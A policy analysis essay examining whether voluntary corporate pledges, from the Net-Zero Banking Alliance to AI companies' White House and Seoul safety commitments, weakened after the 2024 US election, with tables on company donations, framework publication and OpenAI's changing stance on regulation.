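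Republican officials were attacking the alliance well before the 2024 election. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded that six large US banks hand over documents about their membership. Republicans in Congress argued that competitors who jointly agreed to limit lending to fossil fuel companies could be breaking antitrust law. All six banks remained members for another two years.

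They then left within five weeks of one another, between Trump's election and his inauguration. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, Wells Fargo on 20 December, Citigroup and Bank of America on 31 December, Morgan Stanley on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan Chase on 7 January.

The banks gave other reasons in public. Goldman Sachs pointed to tighter reporting requirements from regulators and said it could meet its climate goals alone. Citigroup said it would support a related group's work on finance for developing countries, and JPMorgan said it would work independently. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) describes the departures in the context of antitrust allegations from US lawmakers. A bank facing such allegations has little reason to cite them, since doing so might look like an admission.

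Morgan Stanley said that its commitment to net zero was unchanged, and several other banks said they would pursue their climate goals outside the alliance. This was plausible, because the antitrust complaint concerned banks acting together, so a bank could reduce its legal risk by leaving and still keep every target it had set. But in February 2025 Wells Fargo dropped both its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets for the emissions it finances. It said that the targets had depended on conditions outside its control, such as public policy and technology, and that many of these had not materialized.

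The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it loosened the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on global warming, and Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes the new guidance as more flexible. Members continued to leave. Canadian banks had already begun to do so, and large British banks followed that summer. In late August the alliance suspended its work and asked its members to vote on its future. It closed on 3 October 2025 but left its guidance online for any bank to use. A similar alliance of asset managers had suspended its activities early that year, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025).

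The timing is stronger evidence of the election's influence here than it is for the donation pledges. Six competitors had stayed through two years of legal demands, then left at almost the same time, before the new president could change any rule. Some may simply have followed Goldman Sachs, since each departure made the next less conspicuous and left the remaining banks more exposed.

In the banks' case, the election raised the expected cost of keeping the pledge, whereas in the earlier example of a testing pledge it changed the penalty for breaking it. If a hostile government raises the annual cost of keeping the testing pledge from 10 to 18, the company will break it even when a breach would cost 15.

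### Wording, monitoring and the cost of breach

A targeted donation pledge covered 147 people and ruled out one kind of payment, so a single payment of that kind to any of them could break it. The banks' main goal was set for 2050, almost 30 years away, and few of the executives who signed up to it will still be in charge then. The interim targets came sooner, but the banks had chosen them and could revise them.

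Anyone could check the donation pledges against FEC filings, and several organizations did so for years. But the database behind ProPublica's *Fortune 500 Companies Have Given Millions to Election Deniers Since Jan. 6* leaves out leadership PACs, trade associations, super PACs and personal gifts. Outsiders knew much less about the banks. They could see which banks had left the alliance, but had to rely on the banks' own figures for the emissions financed by confidential loans.

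Breaking either pledge carried little penalty. Companies that resumed donations faced critical articles and perhaps some annoyed employees, and the alliance could not fine a bank for leaving. But keeping a pledge could be risky. Just before the 2022 midterms, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said Republicans would not forget which companies had cut off the objectors. Close monitoring did little to save the donation pledges in the long run, because the breaches it exposed had few consequences.

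The hypothesis for the AI cases is that a safety pledge will outlast a change of government if breaches would be easy to recognize, outsiders can check for them, and people the company depends on, such as its researchers, would penalize it for them. Pledges that don't meet these conditions should weaken as public attention fades, whoever governs. Even pledges that do meet them should weaken if officials start to punish companies for keeping them, and joint pledges should fail before companies' own policies do.

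The evidence is weakest on the role of wording. Companies with targeted pledges kept them longer, but they also had more employees who cared, so precise wording may be a sign of commitment more than a cause of it. Precise wording also did more to delay reversals than to prevent them, as Microsoft's pledge shows. The hypothesis would be doubtful if AI companies dropped precise, checkable pledges as readily as vague ones, or if the timing of their reversals matched rivals' product releases rather than elections.

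## Safety pledges to the Biden White House and the Seoul summit after the 2024 election

AI companies made two sets of safety commitments to governments before the 2024 election. They made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House from July 2023, and further commitments to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine companies signed both. The two texts overlap a good deal, but only the White House pledges were backed by a US president, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the election changed.

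### The eight White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight promises. Companies would:

1. Have people inside and outside the company attack new models to find dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would cover weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-copying and bias.
2. Share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and with one another.
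3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against thieves and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI produced a sound or an image.
6. Publish a report on each major new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
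8. Build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

Seven companies signed the White House safety pledges in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The July 2023 text limited several of the promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 among the examples. If that frontier moves with every release, a company that trails its rivals never has to comply with them. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that the White House changed the wording in September to compare models with the company's own best model instead.

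The White House pledges had no fixed end date. The companies said they "intend" the pledges to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. That wording is weaker than a promise, but it does not tie the pledges to Biden's time in office. The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Some states have passed laws that address some of the same issues, but the pledges do not specify whether a state law would be enough to end them.

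### What President Trump revoked

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed federal agencies to review what they had done under the Biden order and undo anything that held back American AI.

Neither order cancelled the companies' pledges, and neither could have. An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot take back a promise that a company made in its own name, although a president can make clear that nobody in government minds whether the company keeps it. The pledges did not rest on the Biden order either, because the first of them came three months earlier. The fact sheet that announced them, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*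 reproduces, mentions an executive order only as something the administration was still developing. (AGORA is an archive of AI laws and policies.)

The revocation changed the companies' incentives. The White House had described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", so the companies signed expecting rules to follow. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the revocation reduced outside constraint on AI companies, but attributes the revocation to the second order. In the earlier testing-pledge example, this is the change from a government under which a company loses 15 for a breach to one under which it loses 4.

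The election made regulations that would have ended the pledges less likely. Under the duration clause, the companies had therefore promised, on paper, to keep the pledges for longer, just as much of the reason for keeping them disappeared. In September 2026, Trump signed his own voluntary safety accord with six companies.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues tried to measure whether the sixteen companies had done what they promised. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, taking the wording from the White House text. For example, the commitment on harms to society became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

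Phrases like these don't specify what counts as compliance, so the researchers wrote their own criteria. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team publicly and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. The researchers searched, by hand and with an AI search tool, for documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring news reports and leaks. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

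The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff and so had much less time to publish anything.

The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to produce evidence, so the researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the early signatories' existing practices better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI or Anthropic might have tested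 its models just as thoroughly without promising the White House it would.

Protection of model weights was the weakest area. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was either 17 or 23 per cent, depending on whether Palantir received zero, as the study's text says, or full marks, as its detailed scores show. Some silence on this subject is sensible, since a full description of a company's security would help a thief, and a few of the signatories hardly develop models. The average of 34 per cent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because outsiders need to know about a reward for it to encourage reports. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for its existing reward program but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

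Companies averaged 35 per cent on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk in the White House text. Only they earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body set up under Biden. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

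The highest average, 92 per cent for watermarking, is misleading because half of the companies did not make audio or image models and received all four points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. It does not necessarily mean that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish what they were doing, so a company could have kept the others in private. A point does not guarantee good conduct either. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this but gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other behavior contradicted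 it.

### What the scores can show about the election

The study was published in 2025, but its evidence stops 20 days before Trump's inauguration. It therefore describes the companies at the end of Biden's presidency and cannot show whether they kept their promises less faithfully under Trump.

It cannot show an earlier trend either, because nobody had scored the companies before. The closest thing to an earlier score is a July 2024 survey by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss. Six of the first seven signatories described their own progress, and Inflection did not reply. The magazine found evidence of work on red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of work on sharing information, encouraging outside reports and publishing results. Its conclusions broadly match the later scores, but it gave no figures to compare with them.

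The study shows that companies were missing nearly half the points while the government that had asked for the pledges was still in office. Trump's arrival cannot explain those gaps, unless companies had stopped trying months before the vote because they expected him to win. If a signatory has no reward program for reporting AI flaws in 2026, for example, its 2024 scores could show whether that gap predates the change of president.

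Scoring the companies again with the same 30 questions would help, but a lower score would not necessarily mean that a company had changed its behavior. All sixteen companies earned a point for belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and OpenAI and Anthropic each earned another for their agreements with the institute, so every score could have dropped if Trump had closed it. His administration instead kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, still lists the center as one of its outside testers.

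### A pledge that vanished from a website

A company can also distance itself from a pledge by no longer mentioning it. In early March 2025, about six weeks after the inauguration, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

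By late August 2025 Anthropic had restored the reference, and its page listed the White House pledges fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. An archived copy that Anthropic labels November 2024 has the same list, but it also describes an economic index that the company launched in February 2025, so the label does not prove what the page contained before the removal. Both the archived copy and the July 2026 version link the company's practices to particular pledges, section by section. These links repeatedly cite the Seoul commitments but never the 2023 White House commitments.

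An electoral explanation fits the removal, because in March 2025 a company gained little in Washington by advertising promises it had made to Biden. It fits the return less well, since Trump was still president and nothing suggests that his administration had come to like the pledges. Criticism is a more likely reason for the return. That would be a rare case of bad press having a quick effect, though restoring a line on a web page takes almost no effort.

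None of this shows that Anthropic tested its models less during those months. Wang and colleagues recommend the same page as an example to other companies because it matches promises to actions, and that detail also made the removal easy to spot. They name only eight signatories, including Anthropic, that had publicly discussed how they were meeting the pledges. Companies that had never mentioned their pledges could abandon them without having to remove any public text.

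### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, xAI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi.

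The Seoul signatories reaffirmed a list of good practices that matches the eight White House commitments almost item for item. A company that signed both had therefore repeated its White House promises in front of two foreign governments, and could not treat them as a purely American matter that ended with Biden's presidency.

The Seoul commitments added a promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In its framework, each company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

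Outsiders can check whether a company met the deadline for its framework far more easily than whether it kept its promise to hold back a dangerous model. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change in public. If tests in March show that a model is close to the threshold, the company can raise the threshold in April, publish its reasons and release the model in May without violating the text of the commitments.

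### Who published a framework, and when

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project graded all sixteen signatories in a tracker, and Journal of Cyber Policy reported the results in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Ten had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitments, and six received an F. Anthropic had the best grade, a B-.

The test was strict, since a company could publish a framework on time and still fail on its content. Meta had released one a week before the deadline and was still among the ten that failed. The Midas Project also found that all the companies' risk thresholds were vague, including those of companies that had met the deadline.

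A later count sets a lower bar, which is whether a company has published a framework for managing severe risks. The count comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with a framework, ten of which were among the original 16 signatories. By then there were 20 signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the government added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

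Of the 12 companies with a framework, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six do all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen months after the summit, fewer than a third of the signatories had a framework with the main elements they had agreed to.

Companies seem to have faced very few consequences for missing the deadline. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that the company has to justify itself to someone, and that someone can impose consequences. Rost rates voluntary AI commitments as failing all three parts. The first rating is too harsh here, because two non-profits could see which companies had published a framework. The other two seem right. The tracker lists six F grades, and no government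 is known to have demanded an explanation from the companies that received them.

### Signatories outside the United States

American companies have the best record of keeping their promises, though they should have the worst if the US election were the main reason for missed ones. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories with and without a framework, and the table below sorts them by headquarters location. IBM and Samsung are in the last column because IBM only summarized its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

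| Headquarters | Published a framework for severe risks | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | None | 01.AI, Minimax, Zhipu |
| France | None | Mistral |

Nine of the 11 American companies published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. Samsung fell short of a promise to its own government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed the deadline set for the summit there.

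The Chinese companies were already under binding rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes regulations from August 2023 that require many providers of generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also promised, through a state-backed industry alliance, to assess their models' safety before releasing them. A company that has to satisfy the Chinese government may see little reason to write another document for the British and South Korean governments, regardless of who is US president.

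Other differences between the companies could explain much of the American lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so keeping the promise took them little extra work. Large American companies also have more safety staff and more powerful models than most of the others, so they have more reason to write such a policy. Without the three early publishers, the American record is six out of eight, still better than the others' three out of nine, but with numbers this small, two or three companies could change the result.

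The dates are stronger evidence. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, after Trump had revoked the Biden order and when their own government was not pressing them to publish. Rost notes that the United States and Britain both declined to sign the joint statement at the Paris summit. The three companies had probably done most of the work while Biden was president, and publishing a document is much easier than holding back a product. Still, they published at a time when they had a good excuse to drop the promise.

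Some of the frameworks have since become less strict. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a safety index in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained the main Seoul elements, so the December 2025 count may overstate how much of the original promise remains.

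The institute and several of its reviewers have long wanted tougher action on AI, so they were likely to judge any loosening of commitments harshly. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. That objection applies only to the grades. Anyone can check whether the four companies changed their commitments to pause by comparing successive versions of their published policies.

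An electoral explanation fits this second retreat better than it fits the missed deadline. The four companies answer to the same US government, and they loosened their commitments while it showed little interest in binding rules. But pressure from rivals could also have led them to do this, so the timing of each company's change would be better evidence than the fact that all four loosened their commitments.

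## Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: donations and changed policies

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had company PACs long before they sold AI models, so their donation records show how evenly they have treated the two parties. In 2025, Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons and Meta refused to sign a European code of practice. Both decisions looked like responses to the new president.

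### Company PACs and control of Congress

The companies openly give to both parties. Microsoft's *Guiding Participation in Public Policy Process US* states that the company "must engage with candidates who hold a range of views", and Amazon has told the Senate that its PAC gives "on a bipartisan basis".

The 2018 figures in the table below come from InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, and the 2020 figures from The Markup's *Big Tech's Year of Big Political Spending* (2020). Google's 2025 figures are the sum of the gifts in a lobbying disclosure that NOTUS published. Microsoft's are an approximate sum of the larger gifts in a donations database run by Citation Needed, a technology newsletter.

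| PAC | Period | Control of Congress | Amount counted | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 cycle | Republican | $985,322 (candidates only) | 50% Democratic, 49% Republican |
| Google | 2020 cycle | Divided | About $1.9 million | Nearly equal |
| Amazon | 2020 cycle | Divided | $2 million | Nearly equal |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 2020 cycle | Divided | Just under $525,000 | Nearly equal |
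| Google | 21 February to 28 March 2025 | Republican | $409,000 | 44% Democratic, 56% Republican |
| Microsoft | January 2025 to April 2026 | Republican | About $800,000 | Nearly equal |

Google deliberately balanced some of its 2025 gifts between the parties. On 21 February its PAC gave $15,000 each to Jason Smith, the Republican who chairs the House tax committee, and Richard Neal, its senior Democrat, counting their campaigns and leadership PACs together. On 7 March it gave $15,000 to each of the parties' four House and Senate campaign committees. According to Chávez in The Nation, it had made the same four gifts in early 2022, when Democrats controlled Congress, one day after a Senate committee approved an antitrust bill aimed at large technology companies.

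The Republican lead in early 2025 came largely from smaller gifts. On 14 March, for example, the PAC gave $2,000 each to 14 House Republicans, many of them in competitive districts, and $1,000 each to three Democrats. These figures cover only five weeks of a two-year cycle, and later gifts may have closed the gap.

Microsoft's PAC gave about $120,000 to the three Democratic national committees and $45,000 to the three Republican ones, even though Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It made up the difference with gifts to individual Republicans.

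These splits followed control of Congress weakly, if at all. Google leaned Republican in early 2025 but had split its money evenly in 2018, when Republicans also held both chambers. Business PACs in general show no clear pattern either. Quorum, a company that sells software to lobbyists, estimates that the Republican share of their gifts was about 60 per cent in the 2020 cycle, 57 per cent in 2022 and 55 per cent in 2024, falling even after Republicans took the House. The FEC's *PAC Contributions to Candidates* (2025) shows that company PACs gave Democrats 59 per cent of their Senate donations in 2023 and 2024, while Democrats held that chamber. This may reflect incumbency rather than control of the Senate, because PACs prefer incumbents and far more Democratic than Republican senators were up for re-election in 2024.

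The 2022 cycle would be a poor test because the pledges Google and Microsoft made after 6 January ruled out donations to most House Republicans.

The PACs are also spending less. ProPublica's *Google Llc Netpac* puts the Google committee's total spending in the 2024 cycle at $737,500, well under half of what it gave in 2020. ProPublica's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac* lists a total of $172,208, about a third of the 2020 figure. PACs are the one channel in which hedging is easy to measure, but they have become a minor part of these companies' political spending.

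### Executives and staff

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, hedges by giving his own money to both parties, which looks like an extension of his job. Citation Needed lists $100,000 from him to a fund run by a leading House Democrat, $50,000 to a super PAC for Senate Democrats, $50,000 to a Republican group called the GOPAC Election Fund and $65,000 to the Senate Republicans' campaign committee. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, gives heavily to Democrats, including more than $100,000 to a group that places technology workers in Democratic campaigns, and his giving looks more like conviction. At Meta, the chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, gave $7,000 to a Republican senator's campaign and $5,000 to the House Republican leader Steve Scalise, according to Citation Needed.

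Employees have continued to give mostly to Democrats. In the 2020 cycle, The Markup reported, 88 per cent of donations from Google's staff and 77 per cent of those from Facebook's and Amazon's went to Democrats. In the 2024 cycle Meta's staff gave $4.7 million, 80 per cent of it to Democrats, according to Fortune (2024). The share was similar at Google and Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025). In 2026 some of Meta's staff funded opponents of their employer's campaign on AI, giving $100,000 to two super PACs that support candidates who favor AI regulation, according to Transformer.

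United for Respect's *An analysis of Amazon and Bezos activity in the current political cycle* found that more than two-thirds of the money in 2023 and 2024 went to Republicans. That total includes PACs linked to the family of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, so it does not contradict Amazon's statement about its own PAC.

### The inauguration and the White House ballroom

Companies put far more money into Trump's second inauguration and his new White House ballroom than their PACs could legally give to candidates. The ballroom gifts pass through a non-profit and are not subject to campaign finance limits or disclosure rules (Bishop 2026, *Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving*). The White House named 37 donors, but Fortune found no amounts for most. The sums became public in October 2026, when The Washington Post obtained internal records. The ballroom figures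 below are from two summaries of the Post's report, Tech Oversight Project's *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026) and Ewall-Wice's *Trump’s Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked* (2026). The inaugural figures are from the Brennan Center and Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump*.

| Company | 2025 inauguration | Ballroom |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $1 million from the company | $22 million from a lawsuit settlement |
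| Meta | $1 million from the company | $5 million from the company |
| Microsoft | $750,000 from the company | $10 million from the company |
| Amazon | $1 million from the company, plus $1 million in free streaming | $5 million from the company |
| Nvidia | $1 million from the company | $25 million from the company |
| Palantir | $1 million from its chief executive, Alex Karp | $10 million from the company |
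| OpenAI | $1 million from its chief executive, Sam Altman | None reported |

Minkin, of the campaign group Issue One, puts Microsoft's inaugural gift at $1 million, but she wrote in the week of the ceremony, before the fund had to report its donors. Public Citizen also lists $1 million from Elon Musk but doesn't separate his own money from his companies'. The AI search company Perplexity gave $1 million and Scale AI gave $125,000. No gift from Anthropic appears in the accounts of the inaugural or ballroom donations.

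Unlike the other ballroom money, Google's $22 million came from a legal settlement. Trump had sued over the suspension of his YouTube account in 2021, and Google paid the sum on his "behalf" to settle the case, according to court documents reviewed by CNN in a report carried by KTVZ. Public Citizen counts a similar $22 million from Meta for Trump's presidential library. A company may settle a weak lawsuit to please a president or to be rid of the case, and the payment alone does not show which.

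All of this came after Trump had won, so it was not hedging. Meta did hedge in 2016, when it gave more than $1 million to the host committee of each party's convention. According to a 2024 Fortune report, it did not make another seven-figure political gift until Trump's second inauguration, so it gave nothing on that scale to Biden's inauguration in 2021.

Some of the companies may have felt they had little choice. Microsoft told the Senate that a fundraiser had contacted it about the ballroom, and Amazon said it had discussed possible amounts with the fundraisers from August 2025, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Both companies, along with Meta, Apple and Nvidia, had antitrust matters before the administration at the time. Fortune (2026) describes other federal business donors had pending, including labor cases and matters before the financial regulator. The companies had so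 many reasons to seek the president's goodwill that a gift to the ballroom is very weak evidence of a company's views on AI safety.

The gifts also leave the companies more exposed to the other party. In October 2026, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, called for Democrats to investigate the donors once the party controlled committees. Democrats won both chambers of Congress the next month. Microsoft's PAC gives even-handedly, but that may help the company less than its $10 million gift hurts it, because the gift is more than four times the $2.3 million that Citation Needed lists from the PAC and the company's executives combined.

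### State super PACs

Meta has put much larger sums into state elections. According to Public Citizen, it has committed $65 million, more than 370 times what its federal PAC spent in the 2024 cycle. Unlike the donations from OpenAI's president, this money comes from the company itself. It goes to several committees. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California works in Meta's home state, and the American Technology Excellence Project supports candidates of both parties in other states. In early 2026 Meta added Forge the Future, which backs Republicans and began in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats and began in Illinois.

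Google and Meta also fund a separate super PAC for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*. State committees are useful to federal contractors such as Google because the ban on contractors' political donations does not cover state and local elections.

Meta's spending is single-issue, although having one committee for each party makes it look like a hedge. Meta wants legislators who will oppose state AI rules it dislikes, and it backs Republicans in one state and Democrats in another depending on who can win. This spending could still weaken safety pledges, because electing legislators who won't regulate removes the threat of regulation.

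Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Michigan Public that the new spending is "a real experiment". Silicon Valley's political money used to come mainly from executives' personal donations and from company PACs.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In June 2018, Google promised not to pursue four kinds of AI, after several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), by the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google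 would go on working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

On 4 February 2025, 15 days after Trump's inauguration, Google removed the list. In the principles that replaced it, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, and favors projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. A contract for a targeting system would have been a fairly plain breach of the old text, but Google could now accept one and argue that it had supervised the work properly.

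Two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. They therefore wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention the election or directly explain why Google dropped its ban on weapons.

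Employees objected, but with much less effect than in 2018. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired that Google had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. The company had already resisted such pressure in 2024. That April it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. The following month, TIME later reported, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not do so.

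That history weakens the electoral explanation. No government had ever threatened to punish Google for building weapons, so a change of president could not remove a penalty. Its researchers and engineers were the people who could make a breach damaging to the company, and their influence had declined while Biden was in office.

Competition for military work explains Google's decision better than the election does, because keeping its promise had come to mean giving up more business. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, none of which had made a comparable promise. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. Demand for military AI also predated Trump's victory,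 as Biden had told national security agencies in an October 2024 memorandum to adopt the technology faster.

The election may still have influenced when Google dropped its weapons promise. A company that wanted to drop an awkward promise could expect less criticism in February 2025 than a year earlier, and Google was paying attention to the new government. The same week, it told staff that it was ending its hiring targets for under-represented groups and reviewing other diversity programs, citing Trump's executive orders and its position as a federal contractor. No order required it to drop the weapons promise, so it may have left the election out of its explanation because the election was not the reason.

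The promise does not fit the hypothesis drawn from the donation and banking pledges well. It was quite precise, outsiders could check it against at least the company's public contracts, and it began with employees who had forced the company to act. It lasted more than six years, including after Biden took office, but the company dropped it once those employees could no longer impose consequences. Precise wording seems to have helped only while someone could enforce the promise.

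### Meta's refusal of the EU code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Eight days later Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign. He wrote that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went well beyond the act, and that this overreach would hold back advanced AI development in Europe. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European companies had asked the Commission to delay parts of the act.

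The US government had been making similar arguments for months. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and in April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the draft code. Meta had openly asked for this kind of support. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would work with Trump to resist governments that were "going after American companies". He was talking mainly about censorship, but he gave Europe as an example.

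The best argument for an electoral explanation is that a company with that backing had less to fear from refusing to sign. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were under the same US government, and they all signed. xAI, whose owner Elon Musk had spent more than anyone to elect Trump, signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the change of president had been the main cause, more of these companies should have refused.

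Meta's own history is a better guide. In July 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That September it stayed out of the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary EU pledges that more than 100 companies signed, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. Both decisions came before Trump's victory. Meta also had a commercial reason to be warier than its rivals, because it let anyone download its main models. A company cannot control what others do with a model once they have downloaded it, so duties to monitor and limit risks are harder to meet.

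Kaplan's stated reasons therefore seem largely sincere, though they also suited the company. The claim that the code went beyond the act was open to dispute, and rivals with equally good lawyers signed it. Google did so despite complaining that the act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, and Mistral did so even though its chief executive had joined the call for a delay.

The refusal also differs from Google's decision because Meta broke no promise. It had never agreed to the code, and the AI Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs. The new US government probably made it easier for Meta to refuse in public and to expect help if the Commission retaliated, but Meta was already turning down European pledges when Biden was president.

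## OpenAI: changing positions on regulation and its president's donations

OpenAI also changed its stated position on regulation in the spring of 2025, then changed it again in 2026 under the same US president. It has no company PAC, so its political record consists of public statements, lobbying and personal donations by its executives and staff. By far the largest donations came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Some employees donated to the other side.

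### What OpenAI told governments

| Date | Occasion | Position | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Chief executive Sam Altman's Senate testimony | "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | Under Biden |
| August 2024 | Letter opposing a California bill, SB 1047 | Federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws" | Before the presidential election |
| March 2025 | Submission to the Trump White House | Voluntary cooperation, and protection from "overly burdensome state laws" | Two months after the change of president |
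| May 2025 | Altman's Senate testimony | Requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Under four months after the change of president |
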